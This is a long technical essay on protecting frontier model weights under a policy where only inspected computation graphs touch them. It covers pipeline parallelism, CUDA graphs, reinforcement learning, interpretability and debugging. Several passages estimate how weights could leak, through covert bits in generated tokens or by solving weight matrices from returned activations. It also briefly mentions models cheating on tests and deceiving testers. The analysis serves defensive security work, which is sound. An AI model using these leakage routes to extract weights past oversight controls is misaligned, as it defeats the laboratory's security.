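The backward passes follow the same pattern in the other direction, from machine 4 to machine 1. Their slots last about twice as long, but each machine is again busy in 8 slots out of 11, so it is idle for 3/11 of the step, or 27%. With 32 microbatches the idle share would fall to 3/35, or 9%, but splitting the same batch into smaller pieces makes the GPU's matrix multiplications less efficient.

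This schedule, called GPipe, also needs a lot of memory, because each machine stores the activations of all eight microbatches until the backward passes begin. The 1F1B schedule (one forward, one backward) starts each backward pass as early as possible. Machine 4 runs microbatch 1 forward, then immediately backward, then starts microbatch 2. The idle share is still 3/11, but no machine stores activations for more than four microbatches. An interleaved version of 1F1B gives each machine several smaller stages from different parts of the model, which shortens the idle periods but adds messages between machines.

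### Splitting the backward pass and hiding communication

The backward pass through a layer computes the gradient of the layer's input, which the previous machine is waiting for, and the gradient of the layer's weights, which isn't used until the optimizer runs. Under a zero-bubble schedule, a machine computes and sends the input gradient first, then computes the weight gradient later, when it would otherwise be idle.

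DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule does this too, and also feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline, which requires two copies of the weights. The table applies the formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) to the example above and adds GPipe. A forward pass and each half of a backward pass take one unit of time each.

| Schedule | Idle time | Idle share | Microbatches stored | Copies of the weights |
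|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 9 | 27% | 8 | 1 |
| 1F1B | 9 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB1P) | 3 | 11% | 4 | 1 |
| DualPipe | 2 | 8% | 5 | 2 |

The last row understates DualPipe's benefit because it leaves out any gain from running a forward and a backward pass together. DeepSeek-V3's experts were spread over eight nodes, and exchanging tokens between them took about as long as the computation. DualPipe pairs one microbatch's forward pass with another's backward pass, so the GPU can compute for one while the other's tokens are in transit. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the pieces of each pair by hand and tuned how many of the GPU's processors handled communication. They report that the exchanges fully overlapped with computation.

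They did this in a training framework they wrote from scratch. Under a graph-only policy, engineers would have to express such a schedule with graphs.

### A loop inside one SPMD program

GSPMD can express a simple pipeline as an ordinary sharded loop. In a four-stage example, the programmer stacks the stages' weights into one tensor and splits it so that each machine holds one stage. The loop runs 11 times. On each pass, every machine applies the same function to the activations it holds and sends the result to its neighbour. The machines still compute during the pipeline's idle slots, but the program discards those results.

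The result is one traced graph of standard operations, which a gatekeeper could inspect like any other. However, all the stages must have the same structure, and every machine must wait for the slowest one on each pass through the loop. JAX also derives the backward pass as a second loop in reverse order, so the schedule is always GPipe. Programs usually reduce GPipe's memory use by discarding activations and recomputing them later. In a test on GPT-3 175B, Xhebraj and colleagues found that this recomputation accounted for most of the method's disadvantage and affected the step time by about 20%.

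### Several graphs and a scheduler

JaxPP, built by Xhebraj and colleagues at NVIDIA, gives each pipeline stage its own graph. The researcher writes a normal JAX training step, marks where each stage ends, and lists the tasks for each group of machines, such as "forward pass, microbatch 0, stage 2". One Python process traces the step, cuts the graph at the marks, works out which results must move between machines, and sends each group its graphs and task list. Each graph is still an SPMD program, so GSPMD can split the layers further within a group.

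Sends and receives must be ordered carefully, because the job hangs if two machines each wait for the other to send first. JaxPP avoids this by going through the tasks in dependency order and scheduling each send together with its matching receive.

The team compared JaxPP with the SPMD loop, FSDP in JAX, and NeMo, an NVIDIA framework with highly optimized kernels. Times are in seconds per training step on H100 GPUs.

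| Method | GPT-3 175B, 128 GPUs | Llama 2 70B, 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| SPMD pipeline loop | 13.96 | Not reported |
| JAX FSDP | 10.70 | 8.44 |
| JaxPP | 9.64 | 8.42 |
| NeMo | 9.78 | 7.02 |

Xhebraj and colleagues report that JaxPP reached 91% of NeMo's throughput on GPT-3, although JaxPP was slightly faster by their step times. The discrepancy may arise because the two systems count arithmetic differently. NeMo was clearly faster on Llama 2. JaxPP kept 93% of its efficiency when the team scaled from 64 to 1,024 GPUs and increased the batch size in proportion.

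*Piper*, the PyTorch system that requires fully traceable models, takes a similar approach. The researcher labels parts of the model and writes short instructions that place them on devices, split the batch and set the order of work. Piper puts communication and computation in the same graph so it can plan them together. This matters because communication operations can interfere with each other. In one DualPipe test, averaging gradients in the background made expert communication take 1.46 times as long.

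Piper expresses DualPipeV, a variant of DualPipe that needs only one copy of the weights, in 63 lines. On a Qwen3 model with 9 billion parameters and 16 A100 GPUs, it ran 6% faster than Megatron's interleaved schedule. That lead is too small to be strong evidence that DualPipeV is faster, because the two systems used the network slightly differently. Megatron places pipeline stages differently, and the Piper team slowed some links to compensate.

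A scheduler of this kind fits a graph-only policy well. A researcher could submit the traced graph, the stage marks and the schedule, none of which is general code. A trusted program on the protected side would split the graph into stages and run them. Outside code would never receive the activations that pass between stages, so even a strict policy could allow this setup. The fixed schedule would also help against composition attacks.

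Neither system is ready for this use. JaxPP's controlling process both runs the researcher's Python and directs the machines, so a laboratory would have to separate the two jobs. Piper captures only the forward pass as an FX graph. It leaves the backward pass to PyTorch's automatic differentiation, whose graph Piper can't inspect, so the trusted side would need to derive the backward pass itself in a form the gatekeeper can read.

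### Rewriting a captured graph

GraphPP, which Fan and Purandare (2026) presented in April, traces the forward and backward passes together and then edits the resulting graph. In eager PyTorch, engineers often have to write the backward pass by hand to split it, and they may have to coordinate several threads to overlap it with a forward pass. Fan and Purandare call the usual solution "a patchwork of fragile integrations".

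Splitting the backward pass is fairly mechanical with a graph. Suppose a layer computes `y = x @ W`, and `g` is the gradient of `y`. The input gradient is `g @ W.T`, and the weight gradient is `x.T @ g`. GraphPP starts from the input gradient and keeps only the operations that lead to it, then does the same for the weight gradient. The schedule can run the two resulting graphs at different times.

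GraphPP overlaps two passes by merging one microbatch's forward graph with another's backward graph. Neither pass depends on the other's results, so GraphPP can reorder the operations so that one microbatch's communication overlaps with the other's arithmetic. It also moves the collectives that gather sharded weights into a separate graph, so they run once for a series of microbatches instead of once for each. The researcher doesn't have to change the model code, as long as PyTorch can trace it.

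The schedule is a list of short commands. For example, `0F9` runs stage 0's forward pass on microbatch 9, and `(0F9;7B5)` runs it together with stage 7's backward pass on microbatch 5.

In *Graph based Pipeline Parallelism*, Purandare and Fan tested GraphPP on a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3 with 64 H100s and four pipeline stages. DualPipeV ran 71% faster than an eager version of the same schedule. Most of that gain probably came from compiling the code, since the much simpler interleaved 1F1B schedule also ran 49% faster than its eager version. Within GraphPP, DualPipeV was 17% faster than interleaved 1F1B.

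If that 1F1B baseline was the interleaved version, the figures imply that DualPipeV was only about 2.5% faster than 1F1B in eager code. Piper's developers found a similar 3% gain for DualPipeV in TorchTitan. They suspect that its two threads, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, interfere with each other, so the GPU does some of the work in sequence. A team that doesn't want to write its own framework may therefore find complex overlap easier with graphs than without them.

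GraphPP, which is part of GraphTrainer, was tested in a pipelined run, and PyTorch's written accounts of GraphTrainer don't include one. The test model was far smaller than a frontier model. When Purandare and Fan gave their talk, compiling on one machine for all the others was still future work.

A schedule can control the order of operations, but some of DeepSeek's tuning is inside the communication kernels. Hand-written kernels, such as the DeepEP operations that PyTorch handles in its offloading work, appear in a graph as opaque operations that don't show the kernel's code, so a laboratory must vet each one separately.

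### What CUDA graphs record

A CUDA graph records a series of kernel launches on an NVIDIA GPU, including the memory addresses that each kernel reads and writes. Despite the similar name, it is different from the graphs that a gatekeeper would inspect.

CUDA graphs save CPU time by letting the CPU launch a whole series of kernels at once. *GraCE* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary launch takes 5 to 10 microseconds, while many kernels now finish in only a few. In one part of the image generator DALL-E 2, more than 740 kernels needed 3.4 milliseconds of GPU time, but the whole computation took 14 milliseconds because the GPU kept waiting for the CPU.

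The fixed addresses make these graphs easy to misuse. If a program puts its next batch somewhere else in memory, the graph still reads the old location. An ordinary number passed to a kernel also stays at its recorded value, so the results can be wrong without raising an error. PyTorch copies changing inputs to the recorded addresses before each run. Ghosh and colleagues tested 116 CUDA graphs from 63 PyTorch programs and found that 25% of them made the program slower, mainly because of this copying.

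Pipelines add another complication because CUDA graphs often share memory. If the graphs run in a different order from the one in which the program captured them, one can overwrite activations that another still needs. NVIDIA's *Transformer Engine and Megatron-LM CUDA Graph Support* gives the example of a GPU with 80 layers and eight microbatches. If all its graphs share one memory pool, it needs 1,280 of them, one for each combination of layer, microbatch and direction (forward or backward). With separate pools for the microbatches, it needs only 160, which it reuses across microbatches.

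A researcher couldn't usefully submit a CUDA graph to a weight enclave. Making one normally requires running the program on the GPU that will use it, and the recording contains machine code and addresses rather than readable mathematics. The trusted side could instead make a CUDA graph from a traced graph it had already approved, so the researcher would get the faster launches and the gatekeeper would still see the operations.

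### Capturing Llama 3.1 405B

The largest documented example is NVIDIA's entry in a November 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark. NVIDIA captured the forward and backward passes of all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B for every microbatch, including the communication between GPUs. It calls this a full iteration, but the optimizer still runs eagerly outside the graph.

They made eight changes to the software or its settings. Six of them removed these obstacles:

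| Obstacle | Change |
|---|---|
| Code created small values on the CPU and copied them over, forcing the CPU and GPU to wait for each other | Create the values on the GPU |
| Each batch had a new memory address | Copy every batch into fixed buffers |
| The graph would record the random seed as a constant and repeat the same dropout | Store the random state on the GPU and register it with the graph |
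| The optimizer started collecting updated weights early, and the next forward pass had to wait for an event outside the graph | Turn off the early start |
| PyTorch's memory manager made checks that capture forbids | Use a different way to track memory |
| The communication library couldn't register buffers spread over several blocks of memory | Turn off registration |

The engineers also moved the capture off the GPU's default queue and made the warm-up runs follow the same pipeline schedule as the real ones.

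Several of these problems come from fixed addresses or GPU memory management, so they wouldn't arise in tracing. The random seed would need to be handled in either case. The optimizer problem would also matter to a lab that put only part of the training step in a graph, because work that crosses the graph's boundary is harder to overlap.

The gains depended on the number format and the GPU. With 4-bit numbers on 512 GPUs, capture made training 1.15 times as fast on NVIDIA's B200 chips, 1.54 times on the GB200 and 1.79 times on the GB300. With 8-bit numbers, capture gave no speedup on the B200 or GB200. According to NVIDIA, the CPU has time to prepare the next launch while an 8-bit matrix multiplication runs, but 4-bit ones finish too soon. Across several pipelined language models, capturing the full iteration also used up to 19% less memory than capturing each layer separately.

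### Whether speed will lead laboratories to graphs anyway

These results suggest that laboratories might adopt whole-step graphs for speed, whatever their security policy. GPUs are speeding up faster than the CPUs that direct them, and lower-precision arithmetic makes the gap matter more. Mixture-of-experts models are especially affected because they launch more kernels for the same amount of arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a 10% speedup on DeepSeek-V3 from capturing only the fixed-shape parts of each layer, which takes about 7 GB of extra memory. To help capture the rest, it also describes a method that temporarily copies popular experts to less busy GPUs so that the fixed buffers can be smaller.

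But Megatron is the best evidence that hand-written frameworks still work. The same report gives 1,048 trillion operations per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300. The engineers cut the share of training time spent exchanging tokens from as much as 60% to under 10%. According to NVIDIA, users have trained models with trillions of parameters on clusters of thousands of GPUs. The published tests of Piper and GraphPP stop at 9 and 16 billion parameters. Megatron's kernels also made it faster on a single GPU in Piper's tests. It ran one stage of a small Qwen3 model forward in about 30 milliseconds, compared with 40 for Piper. A traced graph could call the same kernels, so this advantage doesn't depend on eager execution.

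Hand-written frameworks do less well when a researcher wants a combination that their developers didn't plan for. In Piper's tests, Megatron had no DualPipe schedule and couldn't combine a pipeline with sharded gradients or weights. TorchTitan accepted the combination but kept full copies of the weights and gradients between microbatches. Piper avoided keeping these copies and could fit batches 3.3 to 8 times as large as TorchTitan's. A lab that often changes its training methods might value that flexibility more than a few percent more speed.

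The performance argument also supports CUDA graphs more directly than traced ones. Megatron's engineers could capture a full iteration while keeping their eager code, because capture runs the Python once and records the kernel launches. The code doesn't have to be traceable, but capture doesn't produce a list of operations to inspect. The engineers did have to remove places where the CPU waits for a value from the GPU, which also cause many graph breaks. A team that has done this for speed has probably finished some of the hardest rewriting that a graph-only policy would require, but it would still have to get the code through a tracer.

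## Carrying reinforcement learning and interpretability work

The training runs described so far repeat one step on batches that exist before the step begins. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers, and other programs usually have to evaluate them, before it can train on them. Interpretability research may have no fixed step, because a researcher often chooses the next experiment after seeing the result of the last one.

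### One iteration of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on code, for example, the model writes several answers to each question in each iteration, a test program runs them, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

| Part of the iteration | Reads the weights? | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | Yes | Graphs, called by a serving program |
| Run tools or tests | No | Ordinary code in a sandbox |
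| Score the answers | Only if a protected model does the grading | Outer loop, or another graph |
| Compute the loss | Yes | Graph |
| Update the weights | Yes | The same graph |
| Refresh the generator's weights | Yes | Trusted service |

The outer loop stays short:

```python
for step in range(1, 1001):
    questions = next(data)
    texts, record = service.generate("generator", questions, copies=4)
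    rewards = [run_tests(text) for text in texts]
    state, loss = train_step(state, record, advantages(rewards))
    service.refresh("generator", state)
```

`state` and `record` are handles. `record` refers to the generated tokens and the log probability the generator gave each one. Both can stay on the protected side. The loop sends back only one number per answer.

GRPO, a widely used method, calculates each answer's advantage by comparing answers to the same question. If two of four answers pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. For each token, the graph then divides the probability under the current weights by the one recorded when the answer was generated. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5. For an answer with a positive advantage, the loss typically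 caps the ratio at 1.2, so this token has no further effect on the update. A tracer can record all of this without a branch because it is arithmetic with minimums and maximums.

Tool calls partway through an answer don't need a graph either. When the model writes a search query, generation stops, ordinary code runs the search, and the result goes back to the model as more tokens. Tinker's customers already write loops like this.

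The harder problem is how much text leaves the protected machines. With 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each, an iteration releases about 41 million tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 131,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so an attacker who controlled the generated tokens could in theory send out 87 megabytes per iteration. At that rate, a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 23,000 iterations. A laboratory could avoid most of this exposure by running the tests on isolated machines that return only scores. Researchers would then need permission to read samples of the answers, and they read samples often because a model that has learned to cheat on its tests can still score very well.

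### Generation as repeated graphs

A language model produces one token at a time, so generation looks like a loop of unknown length. Serving programs run that loop outside the graph, calling the graph once for each token.

The program first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and stores some of each layer's results in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the decode phase that follows, each pass adds one token to every active answer. A scheduler written in ordinary code selects which answers share a pass, removes the finished ones and adds new ones.

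The number of active answers keeps changing, so serving programs prepare graphs for a few batch sizes, like the buckets for sequence lengths. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the program picks the smallest captured graph that covers the batch and falls back to eager execution if none fits. By default, vLLM captures the whole decode pass but leaves attention and other incompatible operations outside the graphs when a batch includes prefill.

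The scheduler needs each answer's length, whether it has finished and how much memory is free, but not the weights. It should still run on the protected side as part of a trusted service, because a 5-millisecond round trip across the boundary for each token would add 50 seconds to a 10,000-token answer. Trusted code could also run the parts that vLLM leaves eager, because the serving program's developers wrote them. Researchers would submit only the model's graph, and would need the infrastructure team's help when they invented a new kind of attention.

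SGLang, a popular serving program, has moved away from tracing. According to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), it used to trace the prefill pass with `fullgraph=True`, split the result and capture each piece. Compilation took 78 to 86% of the preparation time, and developers had to write a fake version of every custom kernel for the tracer. SGLang now runs the model's code directly during capture, pausing for any function a programmer has marked as eager. This makes preparation 3.8 to 5.2 times as fast. On a 120-billion-parameter model, prefill ran 1.70 times as fast as eager code, compared with 1.45 times for the traced version. LMSYS also says the compiler couldn't trace the prefill pass of GLM-5.2, a large open model, although the same article gives a compile time for it.

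A graph-only policy would bring these drawbacks back, because the new method produces no list of operations to inspect. But SGLang's developers have also shown that prefill can have a fixed shape. An experimental mode pads the batch to a set number of tokens and reserves a set number of places for requests, giving unused places zero length. The padded tokens require real arithmetic, but the unused places add very little work. This mode was the fastest in the same test, at 1.93 times the eager speed, though it works with only a few attention libraries.

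### The TorchTitan experiment

In the most direct test of compiled reinforcement learning, a small one from May 2026, PyTorch compiled both the trainer and the generator in TorchTitan. It ran ten training steps with Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using eight H100 GPUs. The times are in seconds.

| Version | Startup | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compilation | 24.3 | 262.4 | 157.0 | 446.0 |
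| Compilation, with CUDA graphs for parts of the generator | 79.1 | 22.0 | 103.3 | 205.0 |
| The same, with batching | 84.3 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 120.0 |
| Full CUDA graphs and shared compilation | 47.9 | 5.4 | 17.1 | 70.4 |

The run became about six times as fast, but 85 of the 376 seconds saved, and most of the gain in training, came from packing answers of different lengths into shared batches rather than from graphs. Generation improved the most because a 0.6-billion-parameter model needs so little arithmetic per token that the time is spent launching kernels, so a frontier model would gain less. On the other hand, startup takes two-thirds of the final time and would hardly matter in a run of thousands of steps.

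The developers' main change was to use a single model definition for training and generation. Many frameworks maintain two, which a gatekeeper would have to inspect separately. Sharing the definition let the trainer and generator reuse compiled code and cut startup by 36 seconds. The developers also had to make vLLM's handling of CUDA graphs work with sharded tensors and fix faults in the code the compiler generated.

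They also made the trainer and the generator agree to the last bit. This matters because the ratio in the loss should be exactly 1 when both use the same weights. If the two programs round differently, the rounding error enters the loss as if it were a change in the model.

The experiment leaves out most of what makes frontier reinforcement learning difficult. PyTorch lists mixture-of-experts models and multi-node runs as future work. GSM8K problems require no tools, and grading them only involves comparing the answer with the correct number.

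Other frameworks are adopting parts of this design. In *TorchTitan Backend*, the reinforcement-learning framework verl supplies the loop, the data and the loss, while TorchTitan builds and splits the model, runs the optimizer and saves checkpoints. A graph-only version would have to move the loss into the graph. The backend supports `torch.compile` but not yet pipeline parallelism.

### Larger asynchronous systems

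Large runs usually start training before every answer has finished. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times the median length, so most accelerators in a synchronous run sit idle while a few answers finish. Asynchronous systems train on completed answers while the generator continues with the rest, so some answers come from slightly old weights.

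Reinforcement learning systems differ in how they handle unfinished answers when new weights arrive. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes drained updates, which wait for those answers to finish, from in-flight updates, which pause them, load the new weights, recompute the KV caches and resume. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes a run that sent out new weights while answers were in progress and let the generator fall at most two steps behind.

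DORA keeps several versions of the weights loaded at once, so the version that starts an answer also finishes it. Meituan, a Chinese company, used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in the company's synchronous system on maths and tool-assisted reasoning, and up to 6.2 times as fast on tasks where the model acts as an agent. However, training on older answers slowed learning somewhat in a smaller test that compared keeping three versions with keeping one.

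Most of this machinery can run outside the traced graph. In DORA, separate programs dispatch questions, queue completed answers and assign machines to versions of the weights, coordinating through messages. None of those decisions depends on the weights' values, so the programs could refer to each version by a handle. The same graph can be reused with new weights, since the weights are inputs and their shapes stay the same. DORA's speed comes from scheduling, though, so it is not evidence that a tracer could capture the model's code at that scale.

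Two operations would need a trusted service. The first is moving KV caches between machines, which Hu and colleagues do to rebalance the work. These caches are often tens of gigabytes and contain the model's intermediate values. The second is shifting accelerators from generation to training during a run, which a laboratory may also want to do. *ReFlow* (2026) says that doing this naively often leaves all the GPUs idle for several minutes while the programs restart. Graphs tied to a particular number of devices would add to the delay unless the laboratory had approved a few layouts in advance.

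### Reading and replacing activations

Interpretability researchers want values that training code normally throws away. A researcher reads the activations at layer 20 by adding an output to the graph and changes them by adding an input.

The JAX function below does both. It uses `scan` to go through the layers and has switches for the layer and the token position.

```python
def run(model, tokens, layer, position, patch, replace):
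    places = jnp.arange(len(tokens))[:, None]

    def body(carry, inputs):
        h, saved = carry
        index, block_weights = inputs
        h = block(block_weights, h)
        saved = jnp.where(index == layer, h, saved)
        swap = replace & (index == layer) & (places == position)
        h = jnp.where(swap, patch, h)
        return (h, saved), None

    h = embed(model, tokens)
    layers = (jnp.arange(n_layers), model["blocks"])
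    (h, saved), _ = jax.lax.scan(body, (h, jnp.zeros_like(h)), layers)
    return saved, score(model, h)
```

With `replace` set to false, the function only reads the activation. It returns `saved` as a handle, and another small graph can use it to compute a result worth releasing. For example, a probe can multiply the activation by a fixed vector and return one number that estimates whether the model represents a statement as true.

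With `replace` set to true, the function performs activation patching, which copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on another. Suppose `score` measures how much more the model favours "Paris" than "Rome". The score is 6 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −5 for one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the first prompt, keeps `saved`, and passes it as `patch` while running the second. If the score rises from −5 to 3, patching that one activation has restored 8 of the 11 points between the two prompts, so the activation probably carries much of the model's information about which landmark the prompt names.

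Because the layer and position are inputs to the graph, changing them doesn't require another trace. A search over 100 layers and 10 positions needs 1,000 patched runs, and `vmap` can put them all in one submission that returns 1,000 numbers. If the layer were a Python constant, the search would need 100 graphs. The prompts have to be padded to the same length.

Researchers have run experiments on remote models by sending them as graphs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that records a researcher's edits as a small "intervention graph", which specifies where to take values out of the model and where to put new ones in. The library sends this graph to NDIF, a shared service that already has the model loaded. Because only the edits change between experiments, a gatekeeper could approve the model's graph once and then inspect only the few operations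 each experiment adds. The library supports PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations, and users can also compute gradients and train small added modules.

Sending experiments to NDIF added roughly the same delay to patching whatever the model's size. NDIF was also much faster than Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back. NDIF can calculate the final score on the server and return only that.

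NDIF is a precedent for expressing the experiments as graphs, but not for protecting weights, because it serves open-weight models and lets experiments use a copy of the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast their 2024 design with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system in which researchers attached arbitrary code to a model. The current version of nnsight, 0.8.4, is more like Garçon in that users write ordinary Python that runs alongside the forward pass and receives real tensors. The 2024 design is therefore closer to what a graph-only policy would require.

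Reading and patching internal states during normal text generation takes more engineering. The standard vLLM package gives no access to these states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which adds access with a plug-in. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records activations during ordinary generation on a model split across several GPUs.

In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) go furthest in using fixed graphs. They surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that each one reads a value, writes a value, or writes only if some condition holds. For example, one method compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, changes the activations at layers 15 to 23 to make the model more likely to refuse the request. OrigaMI compiles such experiments into vLLM's graphs and keeps the condition on the GPU.

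Nine of these methods cut throughput by an average of 1.84%. Steering a single layer made each token take 1.2% longer in OrigaMI, compared with 154% in NNsight and 443% in the popular research library TransformerLens, which both run eagerly. Without OrigaMI, turning an experiment on or off in vLLM means using slow eager mode or restarting the server, which takes 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones. Graph capture accounts for about 70% of the restart time.

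Even a complete graph lacks some values. Fast attention kernels never store the attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. Blum and colleagues had to write a new kernel that saves the scores above a threshold. The kernel lowered throughput by 5%, compared with 20% for recomputing the scores. Under a graph-only policy, somebody would have to review that kernel before anyone could study attention in the fast version of the model.

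### When each result decides the next experiment

An exploratory search might start from the patching result above. The researcher sees that layer 20 matters, tests its attention heads one by one, finds that head 7 has the largest effect, and then wonders whether the same head responds to people's names.

If the rule for choosing the next test is known in advance, it can go inside a graph. For example, patching every head and then examining the neurons that feed the strongest one needs only an operation that finds the largest value, and a fixed-length loop can repeat the procedure. Otherwise, the search becomes a series of small graphs. Each graph returns a few scores, while handles keep the activations on the protected side.

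How long a researcher waits depends on how often they need a new graph. A researcher might run 200 experiments in a day, with each taking a second to submit and run and each new graph taking a minute to compile. If every experiment needs a new graph, the researcher waits for more than three hours. If 180 of the experiments only change the inputs of an existing graph, the wait is about 23 minutes.

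The laboratory can also skip compilation. A trusted program could run an approved graph's operations one at a time, as eager PyTorch does. Each run is slower, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed only a third of a second to patch 32 short prompts on an 8-billion-parameter model without compiling it. For an experiment that will run once, saving a minute of compilation matters much more than a faster pass. Approval then has to be automatic, because a human reviewer would take longer than the compiler.

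Even with instant approval, the researcher has to decide what to measure before seeing anything. Someone with direct access can plot every activation in a layer and notice that one neuron's activation is a thousand times larger than the rest. A graph that returns only the average effect of each head would not show this, and nobody would write a graph to look for it without already suspecting it.

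### What returned activations reveal

The obvious remedy is to return the activations themselves, but they reveal both the model's input and its weights.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from hidden activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, conclude that the last-layer states of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, are as sensitive as the original text. This doesn't matter when the researcher wrote the prompts, but if the prompts are customers' conversations, a file of activations needs the same protection as the conversations.

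The risk to the weights is greater. As in the toy network, anyone who can read a matrix's inputs and outputs can work out the matrix. For a layer that takes 8,192 numbers per token and produces 32,768, a single prompt of 8,192 tokens could give enough equations to solve for all 268 million weights, apart from rounding errors.

Returning only probe scores slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because a researcher can choose a probe that picks out one number from the activation. The gatekeeper therefore has to limit the total data each researcher receives across all their graphs. A limit of a million numbers a day would allow a thousand patching searches like the one above, while an attacker would need at least 268 days to copy that one matrix.

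Some research needs far more data than this. Training a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens from the layer above, for example, would use about 16 terabytes of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The laboratory should train it on the protected side, as an ordinary graph, and return the features' scores on selected texts. This would probably also be more convenient. *eDIF* (2025) describes a trial of a European service based on NNsight, in which limited bandwidth and the lack of remote dictionary learning sometimes hindered users.

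### Which research fits

| Fit | Reinforcement learning | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | New questions, tests and reward rules | Probes, steering, planned patching searches |
| With rewriting | New losses, new attention methods, search guided by the model's internal values | Sparse autoencoders, studies of attention scores, automated searches |
| Needs interactive access | Finding out why a run has started to behave strangely | Open-ended exploration of raw activations |

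Traced graphs suit reinforcement learning better than one might expect from its complicated loop, because the parts that vary most between projects (the questions, tools and scoring) don't touch the weights. In interpretability work, graphs are well suited to confirming an idea across thousands of prompts, but often not to coming up with the idea.

Much of that early exploration may not need a frontier model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied only much weaker models, although this was probably partly because large models are difficult to run. But a laboratory that wants to know why its newest model deceived a tester has to study that model. Such investigations may justify a few supervised interactive sessions on the protected machines, which the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding environments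 would currently rule out.

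## Debugging when only graphs can touch the weights

Much like interpretability researchers, engineers debugging a training run need interactive access because they use each value they see to decide what to check next. The engineers also work under more time pressure, since a failed run can leave thousands of accelerators idle.

Suppose a large run goes well for 39,999 steps. At step 40,000, the loss on one machine becomes "not a number" (NaN). The cause is in layer 61 of 100, where somebody wrote a new gate that turns scores into proportions:

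```python
def gate(scores):
    e = exp(scores)
    return e / e.sum(-1, keepdim=True)
```

A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the exponential of a score above 88.7 passes that limit. Training has slowly pushed the scores up, and one token in this machine's batch now scores 90. Its exponential becomes infinite, so the sum does too, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. The NaN passes through the remaining layers into the loss, and it reaches every machine when they average their gradients.

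The fix is easy once someone knows the cause. Subtracting the largest score from every score before taking the exponentials prevents the overflow and leaves the proportions unchanged.

### Finding the fault in eager code

The engineer first needs the weights from just before the fault. If the training step skips non-finite updates, as in the earlier example, those weights are intact. Otherwise, the engineer has to restart from the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ten seconds per step, getting back to step 40,000 takes about 2.8 hours.

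The engineer then adds a check to the model's main loop:

```python
for i, block in enumerate(model.blocks, start=1):
    h = block(h)
    if not h.isfinite().all():
        breakpoint()
```

The program stops with `i` equal to 61. The engineer repeats the layer one line at a time, prints the largest score, sees 90, and then prints the exponential, which is infinite. Each check takes seconds, and the engineer doesn't have to plan any of them.

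Large distributed runs lose some of this convenience. A machine that waits at a breakpoint holds up all the others until the job times out. Engineers may have to print values instead, or repeat the step on fewer machines.

### Finding it through graphs

An engineer can't pause a running graph to inspect it, so they have to build the checks into it. JAX has a function for this called `checkify`. JAX's *The checkify transformation* explains that XLA doesn't support assertions, so a compiled program can't raise an error partway through. `checkify` instead makes the program return an error value alongside its normal results.

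```python
checked = checkify.checkify(train_step, errors=checkify.nan_checks)
error, result = jax.jit(checked)(weights, momentum, key, x, target, rate)
print(error.get())    # nan generated by primitive div at gate.py:3
```

This adds a NaN check to every operation, including those in the backward pass. The error value describes the first check that failed, here the one on the division. The exponential on the line above returns infinity, which passes the check because it is not NaN, so the message points one line below the real cause.

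Checking every operation adds a lot of overhead, so a team would probably check once per layer in normal training. The outer loop also has to read the error value to detect a fault, and reading it makes the loop wait for the accelerators. A check's message can include numbers computed during the run, so a gatekeeper has to count those numbers towards the output limit.

Summary outputs can supply more detail. If the model uses `scan` to go through its layers, each layer can return its largest value and whether all its values are finite:

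```python
def body(h, block_weights):
    h = block(block_weights, h)
    return h, (jnp.abs(h).max(), jnp.isfinite(h).all())

h, (largest, finite) = jax.lax.scan(body, h, model["blocks"])
first_bad = jnp.argmax(~finite)
```

`first_bad` gives the position of the first faulty layer. JAX counts from zero, so layer 61 appears as 60. With 1,000 machines and ten seconds per step, returning this one number from every machine would release 8.6 million numbers a day. The protected side could instead keep the summaries behind a handle and release them only for a failed step. If the team had been recording the largest score, they could also have seen it rising slowly before the failure.

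The engineer then replays the failed step. The trusted service saves the weights, optimizer state, batch and random key from step 40,000, and the engineer submits a new graph that returns the largest value after each operation in layer 61.

| Operation | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Compute the scores | 90 |
| Take exponentials | Infinity |
| Add them up | Infinity |
| Divide | Not a number |

This is as informative as the eager session. If the engineer also wants to know which token caused the overflow, another graph can return its position. The text came from the outer loop, so the engineer can read it without using the protected machines.

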